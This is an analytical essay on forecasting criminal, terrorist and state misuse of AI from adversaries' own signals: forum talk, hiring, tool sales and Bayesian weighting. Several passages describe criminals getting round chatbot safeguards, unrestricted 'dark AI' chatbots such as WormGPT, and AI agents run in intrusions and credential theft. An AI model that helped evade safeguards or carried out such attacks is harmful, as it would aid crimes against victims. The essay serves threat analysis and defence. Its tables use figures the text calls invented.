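# Using adversaries' own expectations to forecast AI misuse

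## What is being forecast and when a signal should change the forecast

Criminals, extremist groups and state programs all have access to artificial intelligence (AI), and they talk, hire, buy and build in ways that outsiders can partly observe. Forecasters of AI misuse, who work mostly in governments, security companies and AI laboratories, try to estimate when these groups will benefit from AI. One possible source of evidence is what the groups themselves expect. A gang that advertises for machine-learning engineers, or a defence ministry that invites bids for an AI planning system, reveals something about what it expects AI to do for it soon. A signal is anything an adversary says, buys, builds or does that may bear on its future use of AI.

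A forecaster has to estimate when AI will become operationally useful to a given threat actor, meaning a person, group or state body that carries out or plans hostile acts. AI is operationally useful to a threat actor when it makes the actor's real operations cheaper, faster, larger or more successful than existing methods do. A forecast has to name an actor, a use and a date so that it can be scored later. The actor matters because a date that fits a well-funded spy agency will be wrong for a lone extremist. Current practice is weak on this point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that the danger thresholds AI companies set for their models typically have no specific threat model behind them, and that governments' thresholds are vague.

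### Trial, live use and new results

Saying that an adversary is "using AI" can mean four different things. The mildest is trial, where the actor experiments, perhaps by building a prototype or asking a chatbot for help. The second is live use, where AI does part of the work in a real operation, whether or not the actor gains anything from it. The third is operational usefulness, where AI helps the actor, though not necessarily to do anything new, as when a gang halves the time it spends on fraudulent emails. The last is new results, where the actor achieves something it could not achieve before, even if other actors already could.

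Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hostile use of the company's models and of other AI tools, has published reports describing all three, from trial to live use to new results. In November 2025 Google described the first malicious software it had found that calls on a language model while running, and judged the technique "still nascent", which is closer to trial than to routine use. By May 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move to "industrial-scale application" of generative models in attackers' work, which is live use. In September the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, described a new result, because such reach is new for a small gang.

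The evidence on whether AI lets malicious actors achieve new results is mixed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that these actors often use AI to speed up their existing methods and seldom get novel offensive abilities from the models alone. But *Toward Risk Thresholds* collects cases from Anthropic, another AI developer, in which AI helped North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability hold engineering jobs at large American companies, and helped people with no expertise in cryptography sell ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up skilled actors while giving unskilled ones abilities they lacked. A forecaster should therefore expect weak actors to achieve results that are new to them well before strong actors achieve anything new to everybody.

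Terrorist use of AI is further behind. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that AI can make some terrorist activity more efficient and larger in scale, but finds limited evidence that it significantly enhances operational capability. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that AI featured in the planning of several attacks and plots in 2025, again with little sign that it improved the outcome over traditional methods. Those plots are evidence of live use, but they don't demonstrate that AI was useful. The paper also splits AI's possible effect into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of attacks. It rates a rise in attempts and in successes from more autonomous AI as likely or probable, but a rise in severity as only a realistic possibility. Keeping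 these three separate is useful because a signal may bear on only one of them. For example, an influx of novices suggests more attempts but is little guide to severity.

New results are also the hardest of the three to confirm afterwards. Attacks can become more frequent for reasons unrelated to AI, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate columns for the observed trend in each type of cyberattack, the confirmed capabilities of AI, and the likely part AI played. It adds that some malicious actors would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, but an outsider can rarely tell which attacks those are.

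Whether hackers as a class will try AI is no longer worth forecasting. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all of them now use AI in some capacity and that their operations have benefited. If Hultquist is right, the remaining forecasts about hacking concern particular groups, particular uses and the arrival of new results. The earlier stages, such as trial, are still open questions in terrorism and in state weapons programs that outsiders see only in part.

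### What the adversary knows

Whether an actor reaches any of these points depends on capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the actor can do with the models, skills and money it has. Intent is whether it wants the outcome and wants to use AI to achieve it. Opportunity is whether circumstances let it act, which depends on whether it can access a suitable model, whether the target is exposed and whether the police are close. A shortfall in any one can delay the actor, however strong the other two are.

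The usual inputs to a forecast cover these three conditions unevenly. Developers and outside evaluators test models on hostile tasks under controlled conditions, which measures the model's capability more than the gang's. Researchers also compare how well beginners perform a task with and without AI. These studies come closer to measuring a person's capability, though the volunteers are not criminals and face no risk of arrest. Incident counts record cases where all three conditions were met, but only after the fact and only where somebody noticed.

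Expert surveys can ask about attackers' intent, but the experts lack inside knowledge of it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used Delphi workshops, in which participants estimate a quantity, compare reasons and estimate again, to estimate figures such as the number of attacks a criminal group attempts in a year. The argument for a large increase was that finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them takes up most of a group's time, and AI could cut that time drastically. The argument against it was that groups might not want to carry out so many more attacks, because doing so could be too risky and draw attention. Participants also pointed out that a known name is valuable in extortion, where the victim has to believe the threat, and AI does not obviously supply a reputation. A ransomware crew knows whether coding, reputation or fear of the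 police limits its output, while outside experts can only guess.

The argument over how fast attackers will adopt AI agents has a similar gap. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) first presents the sceptical view that attackers may avoid costly, unpredictable and failure-prone tools because attacks need stealth and discipline. It replies that automation tends to spread quickly once it lowers costs, even when the tools are imperfect, and that attackers made money from ready-made phishing kits while the kits were still unreliable. Both positions are reasonable, and both depend on how much unreliability working criminals will tolerate. Criminals' own records of the tools they tried, kept and dropped would do much to settle this. Records of failures are especially valuable because a test of whether a model can do a task can't show whether criminals tried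 using it and gave up.

An adversary's inside knowledge is about its own operations. A fraud ring may know exactly which part of its work takes longest, yet know no more than a newspaper reader about what next year's models will do. When its members predict that AI will soon write flawless malware, a forecaster should ask whether they are drawing on experience of their own work or on general knowledge of AI.

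Expectations can also bring about what they predict. A leader who believes AI will matter pays for developers, computing power and training, so the group may reach live use sooner, even if the belief came from marketing. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo make a similar point about diplomacy in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, where they remark that perceptions of a state's capabilities or intentions "can create their own realities". A second-hand belief is therefore almost no evidence about AI itself, but it may be good evidence about next year's budget if the believer controls some money. A mistaken belief can also delay live use, if the group spends that money on a tool that does not work.

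### How far a signal should move the forecast

A forecaster starts from a base rate, which is how often an event of this kind happens before any particular signal comes into view. Bayes' rule then fixes how far a new signal should shift the estimate. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it will not, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before the signal and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the event is coming divided by its probability if the event is not.

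Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency learned of Bayes' theorem decades ago. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article the agency published, introduces it through experiments in which college students judged the odds between two hypotheses after successive draws of poker chips. The experimenters then compared those judgments with the odds the theorem gave. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, considered strategic warning a natural use for the theorem, with imminent attack and no imminent attack as the two hypotheses. The experimenters could calculate the likelihood ratio because they knew the mix of chips, but a forecaster has to judge the ratio for ransomware gangs because nobody knows the equivalent mix.

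To see how such judgments affect a forecast, suppose the question is whether a certain ransomware group will use an agentic tool in live intrusions within twelve months. An agentic tool is software in which an AI model plans and carries out many steps with little human direction. The prior is 10%, and each row starts again from that prior. All the figures are invented.

| Signal | Probability of the signal if the event is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
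|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boast on an underground forum | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.148 | about 13% |
| Hiring of AI developers by a group with a proven record | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.556 | about 36% |
| Absence of a market that the forecaster expected to see | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.037 | about 4% |

An underground forum is an online discussion board where people trade criminal tools, services and advice. For the boast, multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 80/60 gives odds of 0.148, which is a probability of 0.148/1.148, or about 13%.

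If the event is coming, the boast is twice as probable as the hiring, but it hardly moves the forecast because groups with nothing to show boast almost as often. How far a signal moves the forecast depends largely on the probability of seeing it when the event is not coming, which is the figure forecasters are most likely to neglect. If the group also runs a legal front company that needs engineers, the probability of seeing the hiring when no event is coming might be 20% instead of 8%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 5 to 2, and the posterior from 36% to about 18%. The base rate matters just as much. With a prior of 1%, the original hiring signal raises the forecast only to about 5%.

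The absence of a market needs more careful interpretation, because the drop to 4% assumes that the forecaster would have seen any market that existed. Suppose the forecaster's sources catch only half of such markets. The probability of finding nothing is then 65% if the event is coming and 95% if it is not, and the posterior is about 7%. If the forecaster has no access to the places where such a market would form, the ratio is 1 and finding nothing should not change the forecast.

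*Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a paper by CIA analysts, acknowledges "many limitations" and describes its work on the Middle East, the most complex of its three problems, as less satisfying than the other two. The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is exact, but its inputs are opinions, and a forecaster can multiply the ratios for several signals only if the signals are independent. The rule is useful because it makes analysts write down how often a signal would appear even if the hypothesis were false. Zlotnick also proposed checking such opinions by replaying past crises using only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome.

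### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Before a track record exists, the cost of a signal is the best guide to its likelihood ratio. This idea comes from economics and the study of international relations. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the standard account, in which an action is costly if it uses up significant resources that a state cannot recover, or severely constrains its later decisions. A state with benign intentions could take a costless action as easily as one with malign intentions, so an observer learns nothing from it. Scholars call such statements cheap talk, which in its pure form has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule.

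A signal is informative when it is harder for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones. A group that has an AI tool can demonstrate it working in an afternoon, while a group without the tool would have a great deal of trouble producing the same demonstration. Criminals rely on this difference when dealing with one another. The blog post *Criminal ISO other criminals* quotes *Codes of the Underworld*, Diego Gambetta's book on how criminals communicate, in which an FBI agent who infiltrated the Mafia recalls that everybody was suspicious "until you prove yourself". Claiming to be a criminal, or dressing like one, was not enough.

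Costs also differ in when the sender incurs them and whether the sender can escape them, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies them by these two differences. The examples from crime here are only illustrations.

- Sunk costs are already paid and gone whatever happens next, such as the price of a server.
- Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, as a developer's wages do.
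- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by doing what it signalled. A custom attack tool that earns its price back only through attacks would fit.
- Tied-hands costs arise later, and only if the sender fails to deliver. A seller who promises refunds for a tool that does not work has taken one on.

In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when the costs were high. Reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low. The experiments measured whether observers believed the signals, not whether the signals were true, but the result fits common sense about this field. A subscription to a cheap chatbot is barely better evidence than a boast, and a forecaster who gives full credit to every costly signal will update too often.

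The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. Signals are statements or actions whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, so an actor can send true or false ones at will. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "signal", which covers both categories. Indices, in the definition Casler and Yarhi-Milo quote, "carry some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct", because observers believe they are tied to what the actor can or intends to do. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), traces what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals to this distinction. Jervis's version has an advantage for AI misuse because an index need not be a message to anyone. A gang's payroll, for example, is evidence because the gang had to pay people, even though it never meant a forecaster to read it.

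An index works only as long as the act remains linked to the underlying ability, and observers can be wrong to believe that it is. Senders who learn what observers watch may adapt to appear stronger or weaker than they are. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong actor can gain by looking weak.

A statement can also be informative when making it requires no sacrifice. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows that this is true of threats between states when a threat risks a wider breach in relations, because a less resolved state then has a reason not to bluff. Something similar should hold inside a criminal group. A leader who tells subordinates to learn a certain AI tool gives up nothing by saying so, but a lie would misdirect the leader's own staff. Posting the same sentence on a public forum doesn't carry that risk. Forecasters should therefore record a statement's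 audience along with its content.

Yarhi-Milo tested theories of how observers read an adversary's intentions against more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Decision-makers often disregarded costly signals and gave more weight to vivid information, especially their personal impressions of the other side's leaders. Forecasters of AI misuse might similarly give more weight to a screenshot of a menacing chatbot than to a line in a procurement budget, because the screenshot is far more memorable.

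### Ranking signals and measuring lead time

The signals that outsiders can hope to see are listed below in rough order of cost. This order is a starting point, and a particular case can easily not follow it.

| Signal | What it would take to produce without the intention or ability |
|---|---|
| Forum boast, public threat or prediction | Almost nothing |
| Advertisement for a criminal AI tool | A web page, and some loss of reputation if buyers complain |
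| Training guide or statement of military doctrine | Staff time, with no commitment to spend |
| Job advertisement or public request for proposals from suppliers | Staff time and exposure, with the option to withdraw |
| Paid hire, signed contract or purchased equipment | Money, much of it unrecoverable |
| AI at work in a real operation | The operation itself |

Private messages and records do not fit in this order. They take almost no effort to write, and they are valuable because the writer was not addressing outsiders.

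The signals that take adversaries the most resources to produce tend to arrive last. Lead time is the interval between a signal's first appearance and the event it is meant to predict, and a forecast needs enough of it for someone to act. Observing AI in a real operation is almost perfect evidence of live use but gives no lead time for that use, though it may still give warning of new results. A boast may come years before the event, or the event may never happen. Hiring and procurement are attractive signals because they require real resources and give some months or years of notice.

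Lead time is harder to measure than its definition suggests, as recent reports on AI agents show. In February 2026 Google reported that threat actors were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic AI capabilities for their malware and tools. In September Google published *From Prompting to Autonomy*. ITPro described one of its cases, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. By November Google saw threat actors increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Going by publication dates, interest came about seven months before the case and nine months before wider deployment.

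But the six-hour campaign took place "earlier this year", before the September report, so the true interval was shorter. *Toward Risk Thresholds* recounts that Anthropic had already described autonomous agents conducting multi-stage attacks by November 2025, three months before Google reported the first signs of interest. Google's February signal therefore had a negative lead time for the actor in Anthropic's case, though it may have given most of a year's warning for the wider population of attackers. A lead time is meaningful only when the signal and the event belong to the same actor or population, and when the forecaster dates both by when the acts took place rather than when they were reported.

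## What cybercriminals say about AI on their forums

A single forum post is weak evidence for a forecast, but many posts together are more useful. Researchers have millions of dated posts, and the archives start before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and any petty criminal could try a capable chatbot. Many posts are also practical. A member who asks why a script failed or warns others about a worthless tool is usually trying to get work done and has little reason to perform for outsiders.

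### How researchers sample the forums

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. Their 13 search terms included "GPT", "Claude" (Anthropic's models), "vibe coding" (describing a program to a chatbot in ordinary language and letting it write the code) and "AI". They collected every thread that contained a matching post, along with all threads on boards whose names matched, for a total of 808,526. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, which left 97,895, running to 10 December 2025. Far fewer were about AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt".

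To see what the threads were about, the researchers used a topic model, software that groups texts by similarity of meaning. It produced 122 topics, of which they judged 11 to concern AI, and those never had more than 100 threads in a month. They then checked the model against six boards devoted to AI on one site and found that it had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads there. A topic needed at least ten threads to form, so the model is most likely to miss new subjects, which are the ones forecasters most want to find.

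Topic counts don't show whether AI helped anyone, so two coders read 3,203 threads. They took 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the topics. A language model run on the researchers' own computers picked out the other 2,603. It sorted all 97,895 threads by whether a member was using vibe coding, was discussing it, had changed working practice because of it, or had overcome an obstacle with it, and it put 97.3% of them under "other". About eight in ten of the 2,603 remaining threads concerned AI, but the model's detailed labels were wrong on almost all of them.

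This failure matters because the two labels that come closest to measuring operational usefulness were changed practice, which the model had applied to 244 threads, and obstacles overcome, which it had applied to 106. A chart of those counts, made without reading the threads, would have been meaningless. A trial run on 100 threads had looked acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads carried either label. The model's selection also misrepresented the forums as a whole, because it favoured long, detailed threads on vibe coding, while other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

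The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another 575 threads to see what had changed. The language model had picked 548 of these, so the findings for 2026 depend heavily on a selection method that the researchers had already found inadequate.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read far fewer threads but reached more exclusive forums. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal sites, and asked its AI search tool, "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" The tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After checking a summary of each, they kept 163 conversations, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They left out sexual imagery, bare lists of free tools, and schemes for trading cryptocurrency with AI, which looked like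 bait for gullible criminals. XSS, a Russian-language forum, supplied 49 of the conversations, and others came from Exploit and RAMP. All three forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting. Because the sample was selected for talk about AI and crime, it can't be used to estimate what share of criminals use AI.

### What members say works

Interest in AI was modest at first. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, the security company Sophos surveyed four forums in November 2023. It found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, but almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Some members used chatbots effectively for mundane coding, but the malware they generated was neither novel nor sophisticated.

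Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* repeated the exercise in January 2025. One prominent Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 600 threads in the section where members trade access to hacked networks. A handful of criminals had added AI to their tools for spam and for researching targets, but Sophos found no evidence that anyone had used it to develop new malware. Sophos sells security products and has more to gain from alarming customers than from reassuring them, which makes its findings of limited AI use easier to trust.

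In a much larger study, Hughes and colleagues found a similar split between hacking and fraud. Forum members who could already program said chatbots saved them time, mostly on generic tasks and often in their legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Beginners got little out of chatbots because they could not tell which part of the code had broken, and the ready-made scripts already in circulation served them better. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. After late 2024, ways around the safeguards on mainstream models became harder to find and usually stopped working within a week.

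Their explanation is that most cybercrime already runs on scripts, templates and services made by others, so writing code was seldom what held criminals back. AI spread further in schemes that earn very little per attempt and depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that bring in advertising money, to make social media bots look more human, and to write to victims of romance fraud. One seller of faked personal content described replying to customers with a voice cloned in real time.

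Even here the gains were modest, and the work still took a lot of human effort. Members also complained that AI summaries in Google's search results were taking away the traffic their websites depended on. Some romance fraudsters thought they were losing victims to chatbots. In one thread about selling sexual content online, one member advised another to stress that the woman in the advertisement was real, and to charge more for it.

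The pattern changed in January 2026, when large numbers of members began using Claude for coding, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. They used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and much less for code specific to crime. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. In another common kind of thread, members announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. Members also discussed agentic tools, mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. A plain keyword count also shows a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026, so the evidence for this change does not come only from the skewed sample of threads read for the study.

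The researchers concluded that up to mid-2026 there was no empirical evidence of major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. In the previous section's terms, AI was in live use across much of the underground and operationally useful to skilled members, but there was no sign on the forums of new results in hacking.

### Doubts, barriers and security fears

Dupont and colleagues interpret their conversations with the diffusion-of-innovation model, which the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s to explain how new practices spread. In this model a person goes through five stages:

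1. Knowledge: the person learns that the innovation exists and how it works.
2. Persuasion: the person forms an opinion of it, often by talking to peers.
3. Decision: the person adopts or rejects it, usually after a trial.
4. Implementation: the person puts it to use.
5. Confirmation: the person keeps it, adapts it or drops it.

People adopt an innovation faster if it has a clear advantage over what they already use, fits their needs and values, is simple, is easy to try, and produces results that others can see. Rogers also grouped people by when they adopt. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early and late majorities 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. The total number of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve that starts nearly flat, so low use in the early years is weak evidence that use will stay low.

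Dupont and colleagues describe criminal use of AI in the first half of 2025 as being at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with expertise limited to a small core of innovators. They point out that AI made up little of the discussion and that forum members still disagreed on basic questions, such as whether to use mainstream or criminal models and which crimes AI suited. These disagreements are good evidence of an early stage, but the amount of discussion is less reliable evidence because people may stop talking about a tool once it becomes routine.

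A decline in forum threads about a use of AI can mean that it succeeded or that it failed, and a forecaster cannot tell which from thread counts alone. Hughes and colleagues may have found an example of each. Threads about writing articles automatically peaked early and then declined steadily, which they read as a sign of success because members had shared methods until the methods worked. Threads about criminal chatbots also declined, from early 2024, but the posts in them suggested disappointment.

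Dupont and colleagues found that 17.6% of the conversations they analysed focused on worries about AI. In half of these, members doubted AI's value for crime, complaining that its code was full of errors and that the tools could not handle complex tasks. A smaller group, 3.2% of all conversations, concerned the risk of getting caught. Experienced members assumed that AI companies monitor what users type and cooperate with the police. They also suspected that a chatbot from a fellow criminal could be a police trap or a way to take what its users had stolen. Running a model on one's own computer avoids some of these dangers, but members complained that such models were much weaker than commercial ones.

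Some of the reasons criminals give for rejecting AI last longer than others. Complaints about bad code concern the models of early 2025 and may be out of date within months, but a better model won't reassure someone who thinks the police are reading their prompts. Forecasters should therefore record the reason a criminal gives, because it indicates what would have to change before that person adopts AI.

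Some of the scepticism may also be self-interested. One member insisted that good malware still needs advanced technical knowledge, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Skill brings status on these forums, and experienced members often mock people who post code that a chatbot wrote. A skilled member who gets good results from AI therefore has a reason to keep quiet about using it. Forum opinion probably understates how much AI helps skilled members.

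Forum members also reacted with disbelief and worry to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities and link them together about as well as highly skilled people, and had decided not to release it publicly. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes established forum members debating the news, some sceptical and many speculating about what generative AI could do. Palmer's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (2026) reports that cynics accused corporate executives of "overreacting", while others feared that AI would take paid work from people who write malware by hand. Few if any of the cynics can have tried the model, so they were reacting only to the company's announcement. The fear about pay deserves more weight, since malware writers know what their customers will pay for.

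### The argument from the missing market

Hughes and colleagues base much of their case on what they did not find on the forums. They argue that if AI had made hacking much easier, people would have begun selling tools or services built on it, and others would have posted guides. They found no serious malware for sale that contained a language model, and no market in AI services for setting up servers or managing networks of hijacked computers. Members shared hardly any prompts except those for getting around safeguards.

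This silence is worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, forum sellers turn interest into products quickly. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, and its developers later admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. If a market can form that fast around a poor product, one should also form around a good one. Second, members posted at length about using AI successfully for spam, bots and romance fraud, so the researchers had some grounds to expect similar posts about hacking.

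Criminals are also less discreet than one might expect. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaked database of one large forum, nulled.io, from 2015 and 2016. A quarter of the posts that opened a thread were explicitly about crime, though about two-thirds of the members who opened threads posted only harmless or ambiguous content. On a forum like that, enough people talk for news of a working method to get out, even if most of those who know about it say nothing.

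The main objection is that the forum data leave out the people most likely to succeed with AI. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, and the study deliberately excludes serious organised crime and state hackers. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) also describes threat actors turning to the messaging service Telegram as police pressure reshapes the underground economy. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their sample includes vetted forums and they still found mostly experimentation there, but it ends in July 2025.

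Successful users also gain by keeping quiet, because a method loses value once rivals copy it or defenders learn to block it. Dupont and colleagues list this among the limits of their data. A member in the CrimeBB sample similarly wrote that people who earn real money from AI-generated influencers "would never want to attract any attention to themselves and their work". People who use AI without announcing it still leave other traces. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines.

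The open forums contained little or no evidence of at least two uses of AI. Defenders had seen criminals experiment with generative AI in corporate fraud, but forum members mostly discussed news reports about it. Hughes and colleagues infer that more professional groups carry out this activity. Chinese state hackers were using AI agents in attacks by late 2025, when forum members were barely discussing agents for the logistics of cybercrime.

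The study's own findings suggest that AI can be useful to cybercriminals even without a market in special tools, because mainstream subscriptions can meet their needs. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the agentic tools that legitimate companies already offer. Demand would then appear as a trade in accounts for mainstream tools, and the researchers did find a lively one. The mass adoption of Claude in 2026 fits this pattern.

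Hughes and colleagues accept that their data miss closed groups and people who find uses for AI but don't talk about them. They argue that the open forums are still among the big active markets, so a real disruption elsewhere would spread to them. This is plausible for a technique that is easy to copy, but much less so for one that depends on a large staff or a secret source of vulnerabilities. Spreading also takes time, so the forums could show no sign of a technique for months after a closed group had succeeded with it.

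Finding no market should therefore lower the forecast more for some actors than for others. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AI has become useful for hacking among open-forum members, that this has an 80% chance of producing a market, and that researchers have an 80% chance of noticing a market if there is one. Researchers would then find nothing 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If they would find nothing 95% of the time when AI is not useful, the likelihood ratio is 0.36/0.95, or about 0.38, so finding nothing cuts the odds that AI is useful by more than half. For a closed group, the chance of producing a market might be 30% and the chance of researchers noticing it 40%. They would then find nothing 88% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.93, and the forecast would barely change.

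The market for AI crime tools may also have developed late. *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a surge in AI-powered crime tools on the dark web in June. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that the security company Bitsight had found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67% jump in talk about AI agents. Both reports rely on companies that sell security, and a tool on sale need not work, as WormGPT showed. But the October report is later than anything in the CrimeBB sample, and it describes the kind of product that Hughes and colleagues had expected a real breakthrough to produce.

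### Predictions and present experience

Most posts quoted in these studies are about what a member has tried, wants to buy or has read in the news. The predictions that do appear are too vague to score. In 2023 a member of Exploit guessed that version 5 or 7 of ChatGPT would amount to "full-fledged AI". The member named no crime or date, and the release of GPT-5 since then does not settle whether the guess was right. In the January 2025 survey, Sophos quotes a member who announced the world's first autonomous AI system for controlling malware, then conceded that it was "still just a product of my imagination for now". Members in Dupont and colleagues' sample discussed AI agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. Even the sceptics hedged, and one added that things could change in the near future.

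Forecasters may learn more from which forum members discuss future uses of AI than from what those members predict. In 2023 Sophos found that members of the more professional forums, especially Exploit, tended to discuss whether future uses were feasible, while members of the less skilled forums experimented with the technology. Sophos suggests that the skilled members thought it was still too immature for crime. A forecaster who counted only experiments would have tracked the beginners and missed the skilled members who were waiting for better models.

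The shortage of clear predictions may partly reflect the fact that neither academic study set out to collect expectations. Hughes and colleagues asked about interest, adoption and economic effects, and Dupont and colleagues present forum data as a way to move beyond forecasting exercises. Someone could return to the same threads, record every statement about the future with its date and its author's history, and score those that are specific enough.

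Forum members also revealed some of their expectations through what they did or worried about. In March 2025 members of Exploit asked for a section devoted to AI, and the administrators created it. One member wrote, "We are lagging behind, comrades". A new section takes little effort to create, but the request suggests that members expected to have more to discuss. Members of the CrimeBB forums grew anxious from mid-2025 about losing legitimate programming work to AI, and in 2026 many reported that freelance jobs were drying up. Their worry is the closest thing to a successful forecast in either study, though it concerned a trade they knew firsthand and some already described the loss of work as a fact by late 2025. Hughes and colleagues think that such losses could push skilled developers into crime, which would increase the number of capable attackers regardless of how much AI helps each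 one.

Researchers and forum members also seem to focus on different risks. In the University of Strathclyde's announcement of the CrimeBB study, Thomas said the more immediate risk is that organisations and individuals are hurriedly adopting poorly secured AI systems, which gives criminals new weaknesses to exploit. Forum members had hardly discussed this, apart from repeating news stories and noting a few badly built websites, so if Thomas is right, anyone reading the forums would have had almost no warning of it.

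The change in January 2026 is a rough test of how well forum opinion predicts AI use. During 2025 members had become, if anything, more doubtful about AI, but then they took up Claude in large numbers. In hindsight, the increase in threads about AI coding assistants was a better sign than members' general mood. The sceptics were right that AI still did not turn beginners into competent hackers. But on ordinary coding, a forecaster would have learned more from the tools legitimate programmers were starting to use than from what criminals thought of them.

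## Hiring, tool sales and prices in criminal markets

Criminals spend money on AI when they hire people, buy tools and pay for access to models. This spending should be better evidence than their talk on forums, but outsiders rarely see the payments. They see a job advertisement, an installed copy of a program or an asking price, any of which can appear without a criminal having spent much.

### Job advertisements

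From 1 January 2026, Sophos researchers saw more offers to hire or partner with people who could use AI on someone else's behalf. Several members who posted these offers were already known for recruiting coders, blockchain developers and people skilled at tricking victims. They now wanted prompt engineers, who write instructions that get good results from a model.

A job advertisement is useful evidence because it describes an ability the employer wants and probably lacks. A gang that advertises for a prompt engineer expects chatbots to be worth a wage, and forecasters get some warning because the gang still has to find someone and put them to work. The recruiter's history also helps, since someone who regularly fills other roles is more likely to be serious about hiring than a newcomer.

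However, Sophos does not say how many advertisements there were, so the increase could have been from two to six or from 20 to 200. It also does not report whether anyone took the jobs. An advertisement costs little until the employer pays someone, and on a criminal forum it may be a trick to rob applicants or a police trap. Even with a careful count, a rise in posts could mean that hiring is failing, because recruiters who find nobody will post again.

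Criminals with AI skills also advertise their services. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes posts in Dupont and colleagues' sample that offered hourly help with setting up models and connecting them to existing tools. That sample ended in July 2025, so some people were selling this kind of labour at least five months before Sophos noticed more employers looking for it.

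Job offers increased in the same month that many forum members took up Claude for coding, so the increase was not an early sign of that change. It may have been an early sign of something later, but nobody has traced the recruiters to find out. Researchers could keep a better record by counting distinct recruiters each month rather than posts, comparing that count with the number of recruiters for all other roles, and noting how long each vacancy stayed open. They would need feedback from workers or a leaked payroll to show that a gang had filled the job.

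### Dark AI as a false alarm

Dark AI, or chatbots sold to criminals as free of safety limits, is the clearest case of a market signal that misled people. Hughes and colleagues found that a forum member announced such a product in the first quarter of 2023. The seller claimed it would let anyone carry out every kind of illegal activity from home, and listed saving results to a text file as one of its features. WormGPT followed in June. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that FraudGPT appeared at about the same time for a few hundred dollars a month.

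WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023, after attention from the press and police, and its developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. Sellers kept announcing new models on most of the major forums until late 2024. Hughes and colleagues found many members asking for free access to them and very little discussion of whether they were useful. A forecaster in the summer of 2023 could reasonably have taken the products then on sale for the start of an industry in AI-written malware, because they had names, subscription prices and eager customers.

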